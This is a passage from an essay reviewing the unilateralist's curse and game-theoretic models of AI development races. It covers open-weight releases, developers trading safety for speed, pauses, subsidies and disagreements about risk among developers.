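In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but doubts that it often matters. He finds it hard to believe that a single city would start a geoengineering project while the rest of the world objected, because international negotiations make countries share information and compare estimates. In other fields, later checks catch the mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because much of that testing is meant to find such problems. Market economies even depend on people who back ideas that most others think are worthless, though most of those ideas probably are worthless.

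Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. There is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on models, and their estimates differ widely. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The researchers defended this work against critics with safety reviews designed for ordinary science. For weak regulation he cites leaded gasoline, which came into use when governments were poor at controlling pollution. New technologies often have no rules, and a large company can distribute a popular product so widely that regulators will struggle to withdraw it. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three groups.

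Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, rejects the principle of conformity for most fields. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a missile warning was false. The post argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back too much, and that giving them another reason to defer would slow progress. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but claims that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

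Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. If one tests the principle on history, they write, it is "not at all clear" that following it would have done good on balance. In the 2013 version, they write that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget a larger number who failed, or that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 version adds that the mavericks may have been lucky. If they were all in effect betting that science and innovation would turn out well, their many successes may amount to a single winning bet.

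These explanations lead to different advice. If the mavericks were lucky, the principle is still sound. Bostrom and colleagues accept that if the mavericks were making up for too much deference, and people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Too much deference is probably not the main danger among AI companies, since going first may win a company customers and investment, whereas Galileo's independence led to his trial. So the good mavericks have done in the past is weaker evidence about AI than about science in general.

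Some of the post's examples also don't fit the model, which assumes that actors make different errors about the same quantity. Tubman and the slaveholders disagreed about whose welfare counted. One commenter on the post raises a similar objection to the cases of Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Others reply that technology increasingly allows one person to do irreversible harm.

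Another comment gives a better reason to distrust conformity. If most members of a group take their opinions from one authority, their errors are correlated, and their agreement adds little evidence beyond that authority's opinion. A few outsiders who reached the opposite view independently may be better evidence. The commenter advises thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which is close to the third way of following the principle.

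### When one actor can block a good act

Some acts need everyone's cooperation, so the party with the lowest estimate of an act's value can block it. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto most resolutions. In the model, this reverses the problem, because one party that underestimates a good agreement can prevent it. If an agreement has a true value of +1, each party has an 84% chance of signing, but the chance that all of them sign is 42% with five parties and only 18% with ten.

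An agreement to hold back AI would have this problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that a proposed treaty to halt work toward superintelligence would need a joint decision by the heads of government of the nations developing frontier AI. Keeping such an agreement may be even harder than reaching it. According to *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which models how parties make and break binding agreements, an agreement needs every party's signature to begin but almost always allows any one of them to withdraw.

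Waiting requires every developer to wait, so any one of them can veto it by releasing. Governments and companies have their own interests as well as different estimates, so the model leaves out some of the reasons they might refuse to sign an agreement.

A single international project would remove both forms of the curse by leaving only one decision-maker. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers this option but warns that it might need more coordination than states have ever achieved, and that the project could become powerful compared with any one member. The project could also be wrong. In the example, a lone decision-maker still goes ahead with the harmful act 16% of the time, although a project that pooled its members' independent estimates would do better.

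### Which AI decisions one developer can make for everyone

The release of open weights probably fits the unilateralist's curse best. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that published weights stay available and that users can easily remove a model's safeguards. So once the weights are published, the original developer's caution matters less, and the value of the release depends less on who made it.

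People also judge releasing model weights very differently. In a letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) calls them an important part of the foundation for American AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that releasing the weights of a model that could create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Someone could agree with both, but the curse is most likely to operate on models that one developer may see as a useful tool and another as a weapon.

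But a developer's decision to publish weights may have less effect than it appears to. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well.

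If similar weights are already public, another release adds little benefit or harm. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability therefore decides for everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved its open-weight release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models. This is not a general argument for release. In Commey's model, each of four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, is best under some assumptions.

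A developer that starts a dangerous training run can also be deciding for everyone, if the danger is that people lose control of the resulting system. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a loss of control would threaten all of humanity, whichever country's system it was. It matters more who the developer is here than with open weights, because the developer's own security and testing are still in place during the run. As with the winner's curse, real differences in safety between developers weaken the unilateralist's curse.

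A developer that releases a system through its own servers has more control afterward, because it can monitor use and withdraw access. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse persists in a milder form when an act is reversible, since the harm may come before anyone notices it. Even after the developer withdraws access, rivals still know that the system's capabilities are achievable.

Altruism is the hardest assumption to apply to companies. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion of open models. A self-interested company can still overestimate the value of an act, but it can also judge correctly that something bad for the public would be good for itself. The principle of conformity won't stop a company from acting on that judgment, because it relies on people deferring out of concern for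 the common good.

One developer can't ensure on its own that nobody builds a dangerous system. In the original example, removing one of the five agents at random lowers the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 50%. If the most pessimistic agent withdraws, the chance doesn't fall at all, because the most optimistic agent is still there. Developers who leave the field because they fear the technology are probably closer to this second case.

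Some developers say they are taking part because superintelligence would be built without them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes this. If he is right, his taking part does no harm in the model, and in practice it might do some good if his company is more careful than the others. If he is wrong, he is going ahead when everybody else would have stopped, which is when an agent has most reason to doubt its own estimate of the action's value.

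## Race models in which equally informed developers cut safety

The unilateralist's curse disappears when every actor has the same correct estimate of a danger. A race can still end badly then, because a developer that knows the risk may accept it rather than lose. Economists and AI researchers have modeled in detail how much danger this incentive can produce without any selection. Their results limit what we can infer about selection when a dangerous system comes first.

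### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Most later work refers back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that appeared in a journal in 2016. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

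Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. All the teams know exactly how safety affects the risk, and each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s − Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s − Δ* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *(1 − e)s*, since the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The follower has no reason to overtake when *s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s*, which simplifies to *s ≤ Δ/e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *Δ/e*, or full safety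 if its lead is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, and losing would be worth 0.25. When the leader chooses 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the follower, so it doesn't overtake.

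Both teams know that the chance of disaster is 60%, and both would prefer a safer race. If each took full precautions, the leader would still win, and its payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader took full precautions alone, the follower would choose a safety level just under 0.8 and win.

The more capable team wins in this example, as it would have if nobody had cut safety. Competition has made the winner more dangerous, but not through selection. The follower has to run at a safety level of about 0.2 to keep the leader at 0.4, so it loses despite being the less careful of the two.

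The outcome depends heavily on how close the race is and how much the teams mind losing. If the enmity were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe with the same lead. If the two teams were equally capable, the winner would take no precautions at all, however mild the enmity. With more than two teams, the only capability gap that matters is the one between the best two.

### What the teams know about one another

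Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*. Since precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, capability matters more than skipping precautions when *μ* is large.

If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability *1/n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. It also takes on an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε/n*. The expected gain and loss balance when *s = μ/(en)*, again capped at 1.

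If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x/(en − e + 1)*, up to the same cap. Weak teams cut safety because they probably need to in order to win, and strong teams are more careful. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with 0.9 chooses 0.6. The second team wins, so the winner here is both the most capable team and the most careful.

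The table gives the chance of disaster in some examples, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own, as the first row shows. According to the body of the paper, this happens when enmity and *μ* are both low. When *μ* is high, private knowledge is safer because the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever one rival is close behind, which is much more likely. The abstract states in general terms that information makes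 races more dangerous, and people often cite the paper for that claim.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. In that case, adding teams reduces the danger because it makes it less likely that all of them are weak. At a *μ* of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favoring technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little speed. They are less sure about secrecy, which can reduce the danger in the model but also makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach agreements.

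### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the two-team example, the follower can be certain of winning by getting slightly ahead of the leader. The result depends on this certainty, but research is rarely so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead makes the chance of winning rise gradually with the size of the lead. Its model has two states that face the same choice between safety and performance. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability *1/(1 + e^(−md))*, where *e* is here the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *m* is the race's decisiveness.

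Decisiveness, *m*, is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leading state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% of the time if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 60. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its lead divided by enmity, so the 2013 result is the extreme case of this model.

Less decisive races are generally safer, because a given cut in safety gains a state less. If *m* is close to zero, the winner is nearly random, and neither state has any reason to take risks.

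Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous mainly in races where a small lead is nearly enough to win. Not knowing even one's own capability is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but few developers could choose to be that ignorant.

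The model's historical illustrations include the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the United States became secretive and spent heavily to move faster. This fits the idea that states take more risks when effort leads more predictably to success. However, the world war could also explain this behavior, and nobody has measured that predictability separately from the behavior it is meant to explain.

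Another of their cases is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case is good evidence that a state may race because it overestimates its rival, but weaker evidence about safety, because the risk in the model comes from skipping precautions and the Americans mainly responded by building more missiles.

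If the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, each state in the model gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them. When both states contribute equally to overall safety, neither knows its capability and the enmity is 0.9, each chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner mattered, provided it would choose less than complete safety in both cases. This version of the model probably describes AI better than the original, since several developers usually release similar systems within months of one another.

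### The suicide region

These models take the size of the disaster as given. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse disaster doesn't make developers wait if they expect a rival to deploy anyway, as explained in the first section. The paper's model also shows how bad a bet they will accept as a result.

Let *V* be the value of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to whoever deploys it first, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe, and *D* the damage that each of two players suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, deploying first has an expected payoff of *πV − (1 − π)D − I*, and letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of *−(1 − π)D*. A player therefore prefers to deploy first if *V* is above *I/π*, but its expected payoff is positive only if *V* is above *(I + (1 − π)D)/π*. The paper calls the range between these two values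 the suicide region. In this region each player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more if the rival deploys.

Suppose that *π* is 0.9, *I* is 9 and *D* is 180. Players will then deploy once *V* reaches 10, although deployment has a negative expected value until *V* reaches 30. If *D* doubles, they still deploy at 10, but the expected value stays negative until *V* reaches 50. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without delaying anyone. A lower chance of success delays players somewhat, because they collect nothing from a system that fails. If *π* fell to 0.5, they would deploy at 18.

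In the original example, a planner who counted the damage to both players would wait until *V* reached 50. To make the players wait as long, a regulator would have to charge whoever deploys an unsafe system *2D*, on top of the damage that player suffers. The charge has to cover both players' damage because the deployer's own share has canceled out of its decision.

The paper concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, but argues that smaller sums would still help. It proposes that a developer forfeit its deposit for deploying without independent certification, whether or not a disaster follows. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but the figure of *2D* comes from an equation in which the developer pays only if its system is unsafe. A regulator therefore can't use that figure directly to set the size of the deposit.

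Sharing the prize also gets the players to wait in the model, because it makes coming second less bad. In the example, they wait until *V* reaches 50 if the loser is guaranteed 40% of the winnings. A smaller accident that served as a warning would not make them wait if they learned from it only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. It could still help by leading governments to change the payoffs.

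### How the number of developers matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about racing at a loss, but in its model the result depends on market structure. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

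The market also has a critical size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it, yet firms race anyway. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026; two of the three economists work at the school).

In this model, executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic could believe their warnings and still spend billions of dollars to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares, as the first section described, suspect that such people don't really believe what they say. The executives could also sincerely ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that slows everyone would free them from a race they expect to leave them worse off. The model shows that this explanation is coherent, but not that it is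 correct for any particular executive.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In markets with few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore raise the risk in those markets. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

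A firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. In the model of the suicide region, by contrast, rivals race at full speed regardless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help as well, because private competitors would also behave more carefully, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's account.

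### When firms can see each other stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These are only statements, but we would expect them from firms that are racing because their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why it is so hard to stop.

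In the model, two firms each advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Only progress at the frontier is dangerous, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep the profits from what they have built. If a disaster happens before then, both lose everything.

Each firm compares the rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the rate at which it would bring on a disaster. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond the point at which these rates are equal for two firms that have made the same progress. At that point, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. At least one firm always goes as far as it would have gone if its rival could not move beyond its starting point.

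In one of their examples, the danger grows as the technology advances, and these two limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of progress. By the upper limit, the total chance of a disaster is 78%. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, they would stop at 1.0, where the total chance is 22%. So even well-informed firms that can watch each other perfectly can take far more risk than they would without rivalry.

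But developers do respond to danger. Doubling the technology's danger at every stage lowers the upper limit from 3.5 to 1.7 and the total chance of a disaster by that point from 78% to 63%.

This restraint depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps going, and the danger continues in the meantime. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If they notice sooner, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so both may go somewhat too far while they wait.

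In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also study firms that can slow down and speed up again, rather than stopping for good. They assume that safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than AI could. A disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, even during a pause. The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves so that they never get ahead of safety.

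Suppose, for simplicity, that the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Let safety advance at speed *g*, where full speed is 1. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by *β*. Profits grow at *α − β* when two firms race side by side, and at *g(α − β)* when both slow to the speed of safety. Racing therefore adds *(1 − g)(α − β)* to growth. If the disaster rate is below this amount, racing is worth the risk and firms can't sustain a slower pace.

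If a firm's rival will race no matter what, the firm gives up *(1 − g)α* in growth by slowing down and doesn't change its rival's progress. A firm in the lead will still slow down, at least for a while, if the disaster rate is higher than *(1 − g)α*.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, pacing can't last. Above 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race no matter what. Between the cutoffs, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. One industry could therefore race while another with the same firms, technology and accurate beliefs paces.

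Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With a *g* of 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain restraint even when the danger is much smaller. Firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to society.

Restraint also depends on how far AI is ahead of safety at the start. Firms may hold back while they can still avoid the danger. If AI is already far ahead, they may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth during which a disaster could happen anyway.

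Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. A firm that keeps its best systems private for some time before deploying them can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, the firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. This gives some support to rules requiring developers to disclose what their internal systems can do.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

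In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much racing speeds up AI developers. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

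The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the model to reproduce them. The model calculates only the 69 months and the 4.1%. The common rule is also extremely strict. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that halves the share it spends on making AI more capable, from 50% to 25%, takes only 22 months instead of 18. By the same formula, taking 69 months requires cutting that share to about 0.06%.

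Gan separates two reasons for racing: companies compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. When companies spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Gan attributes only 0.75 points of that forgone reduction to impatience and the shared danger, and the rest to the prize. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing these causes, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The prize's share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

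This calculation assumes that the companies know the risk. If they went fast partly because they underestimated it, the calculation would wrongly attribute that part of their speed to the prize. So it can't show that competition for the prize matters more than underweighting risk.

A company that adopts the slow pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because a company would gain as much as before from going faster. Devoting computing power to safety also has a limited effect on its own. If every company had to devote 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

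Open research would help more, at least in an ideal form. If every company immediately published its findings about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result that evenly matched teams are the most dangerous, because the teams in their model can still win by cutting safety. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, which could leave them close together but still racing.

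### Does greater danger deter racing?

These models differ most sharply on whether developers will slow down as the danger grows. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the danger varies in different ways across the models. In the suicide region model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, while Fudenberg and Koh hold the loss fixed and vary the probability of a disaster.

The remaining difference comes from what each model assumes a rival will do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual reason given for still building dangerous AI, which is that somebody else will if we don't. The suicide region depends on this assumption. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm that slows down can cause its rival to slow down too, so its restraint can prevent a disaster.

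*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a different result if reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. A player then decides again based on whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. In the earlier example, it waits until *V* reaches 30 instead of 10, or 50 if the damage doubles. The paper also discusses a 2025 model from the research organization RAND in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. It says the results differ because RAND's players decide whether to race, while its own players are already racing.

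The assumption that best fits AI companies may change during a race. Companies that are years from a dangerous system have time to observe and respond to one another, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Two companies that could each deploy such a system next week are closer to the suicide region. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore predicts that monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint at the end, when a trailing company sees that its rival is about to deploy.

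The models seem to differ on transparency for a related reason. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. A team can use information only to judge how close the race is, and so how much safety it needs to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can also learn that its rival has slowed down, which gives it a reason to slow down too. A developer could reasonably want to publish proof that it has paused without revealing how close it is to the leader.

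Even good monitoring may not prevent disaster if firms don't trust each other to be rational. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version of its model in which each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would have preferred to stop together. A developer can therefore race just because it suspects that its rival underweights risk.

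## Races between developers who disagree about the risk

A developer that really does underweight risk can also gain an advantage, because it spends less on safety and can put the savings into winning the race.

Suppose two developers each have a budget of 100. One thinks the technology is dangerous and spends 40 on safety, which leaves 60 for performance. The other thinks it is fairly safe and spends 10 on safety, which leaves 90. If each developer's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of its performance spending, the less cautious developer wins 55% of the time. If the chance is proportional to the spending itself, that developer wins 60% of the time. If the developer that spends more on performance always wins, the less cautious one wins every time.

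The two developers believe and do the same things in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how decisive the contest is. Their safety spending averages 25, while the winner's averages 23.5 in the first case, 22 in the second and 10 in the third. A more decisive contest therefore selects more strongly for the less cautious developer. If the chance of winning is proportional to spending raised to the power *m*, that developer wins with probability *90^m/(90^m + 60^m)*, which is 69% when *m* is 2 and 88% when *m* is 5. A decisive race among equally informed developers was dangerous because it gave everyone a reason to cut safety, but here it is dangerous even if neither developer reacts to the other.

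A lone incautious developer in a large field will usually lose unless the race is very decisive. Against nine cautious rivals, the developer that spends 90 on performance wins 12% of the time under the square-root rule and 14% under the proportional rule, compared with 10% if the winner were chosen at random. It still wins every time under the rule that the largest spender always wins.

Other advantages can also easily outweigh the advantage of spending less on safety. A cautious developer with a budget of 130 could spend 40 on safety and still match its rival's 90 on performance. In a field where budgets vary widely, attitudes to risk may have little effect on who leads.

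### When developers choose how much to spend

The example fixes what each developer spends, but in the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers choose their spending and respond to one another. Each developer buys computing power at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses *X_p* units for performance and *X_s* for safety, its performance level is *p = B·X_p^β* and its safety level is *s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)*. The safety level is the odds against a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means a safe outcome four times out of five.

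*A* and *B* measure how readily computing power turns into safety and performance, respectively, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. The last parameter, *θ*, measures the trade-off between safety and performance. When *θ* is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe.

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a *β* of 0.5 gives the square-root rule from the example and a *β* of 1 gives the proportional rule. The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody receives the prize and each developer suffers a loss, *d*.

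The developers can disagree about *A*. A developer that overestimates *A* expects a small safety effort to be enough. Jensen and colleagues assume that each developer knows what the others believe and doesn't change its mind as a result. An optimist therefore keeps its high estimate of *A* even though it knows its rival is more worried.

To see how strongly the model selects for optimists, suppose that *A* is really 10, and that one developer knows this while the other thinks it is 100. Assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and set *α* and *β* to 0.5, *r* to 1, and *θ* and *d* to 0. The model's equations then imply that the optimist spends about a third as much on safety as its rival, but wins only 54% of the time despite its tenfold error about *A*. The optimist expects a 93% chance of a safe outcome if it wins, but the true chance is 57%, compared with 69% if the rival wins.

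The optimist's advantage is small because the budget is no longer fixed. In the first example, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer has limited resources, so anything it doesn't spend on safety can go to speed. Here, developers buy as much computing power as they think worthwhile, so saving on safety doesn't automatically increase the optimist's spending on performance. It spends more on performance only because it is more confident of keeping the prize. With these settings, each developer's performance spending is proportional to the chance it gives to a safe outcome if it wins. The optimist therefore outspends its rival by 93 to 69, and the square root shrinks that lead further. If *β* is 1 instead, the optimist wins 58% of the time.

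The optimist still makes the race more dangerous. The chance of a safe outcome would be 70% if both developers knew the true value of *A*, but it is about 63% with the optimist in the race. If a coin toss chose the winner from the same two developers, that 63% would rise by only half a percentage point. Almost all of the extra danger therefore comes from having an overconfident developer in the race, and very little from its being more likely to win.

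A company that can raise money for any project it believes in is closer to this model, while one that must divide a fixed supply of chips is closer to the first example. Selection should be stronger in an industry where companies have a fixed supply of chips.

### Does it help to support the more cautious developer?

If optimism helps developers win, a possible remedy is to give cautious developers an advantage. Jensen and colleagues test this by letting a government or a supplier of computing power subsidize one of two developers, so that it pays half as much per unit as its rival. In their main example, the cautious developer estimates *A* correctly, while its rival overestimates it.

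They find that subsidizing the cautious developer is safer if the gap in beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the gap is smaller, subsidizing the optimist can be safer. A developer that thinks safety is trivially easy will neglect it even when it has resources to spare, but one that is only somewhat too optimistic may spend some of the subsidy on safety.

The result no longer holds if each developer can cause a disaster independently. The chance of a safe outcome is then the product of the developers' separate chances of avoiding one, so it doesn't depend on who wins, and an optimist that loses the race is still dangerous. This version resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor's mistake is enough to cause the harm.

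Helping a cautious developer can also backfire when developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and Jensen and colleagues explain the effect most fully for this case. The cautious developer is the one that thinks a disaster would be worse (a higher *d*). If it gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts safety to stay competitive, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for this by spending more on safety itself. If the less worried developer gets the subsidy instead, it takes the lead and has less need to cut safety. The cautious developer is then behind, but it gives up less safety to catch up than its rival would.

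Helping the less cautious developer was therefore better under many of the parameter values Jensen and colleagues tried. In one example, where one developer's *d* was twice the other's and either could cause a disaster, it was better at every level of *θ*. When they made safety ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, helping the more worried developer became better at high enough levels of *θ*. When only the winner can cause a disaster, a large gap in beliefs about *A* makes it clear which developer to help, but Jensen and colleagues found no such simple rule for *d*.

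A very large subsidy can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, whichever developer gets it, because the favored developer can focus on safety once its rivals can barely compete. This assumes that developers want performance only in order to win. A company that values more capable AI for its own sake might keep prioritizing performance even without a rival.

Jensen and colleagues tested these findings numerically rather than proving them, because the model is too complicated to solve with algebra. They chose sets of parameter values, computed the equilibrium for each, and accepted a claim if it held every time. They call these claims "robust observations about the model's behavior". The model also has no entry or exit, so it can't show whether optimists are more likely to join the race or how long they survive.

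### Optimism about winning

An optimist can also overrate its own ability, which doesn't always help it win. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models two players whose output is ability times effort, plus luck. A player who somewhat overrates its ability expects more from each hour of work, so it works harder than an equally able rival and is more likely to win. But if it overrates its ability a great deal, it thinks it has nearly won already, so it works less and is more likely to lose.

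Ludwig and colleagues, in earlier work that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris discuss, studied players who underestimate the cost of effort. If the players are otherwise alike, this mistake always makes a player try harder and win more often. Underestimating the probability of a harm is a similar mistake, because it makes the downside of going fast look smaller. Believing that one's lead is unassailable is a different mistake, and it may not have the same effect. A founder might make both mistakes at once, so general optimism is a less reliable advantage than underestimating one particular danger.

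### Selection between safe and unsafe strategies

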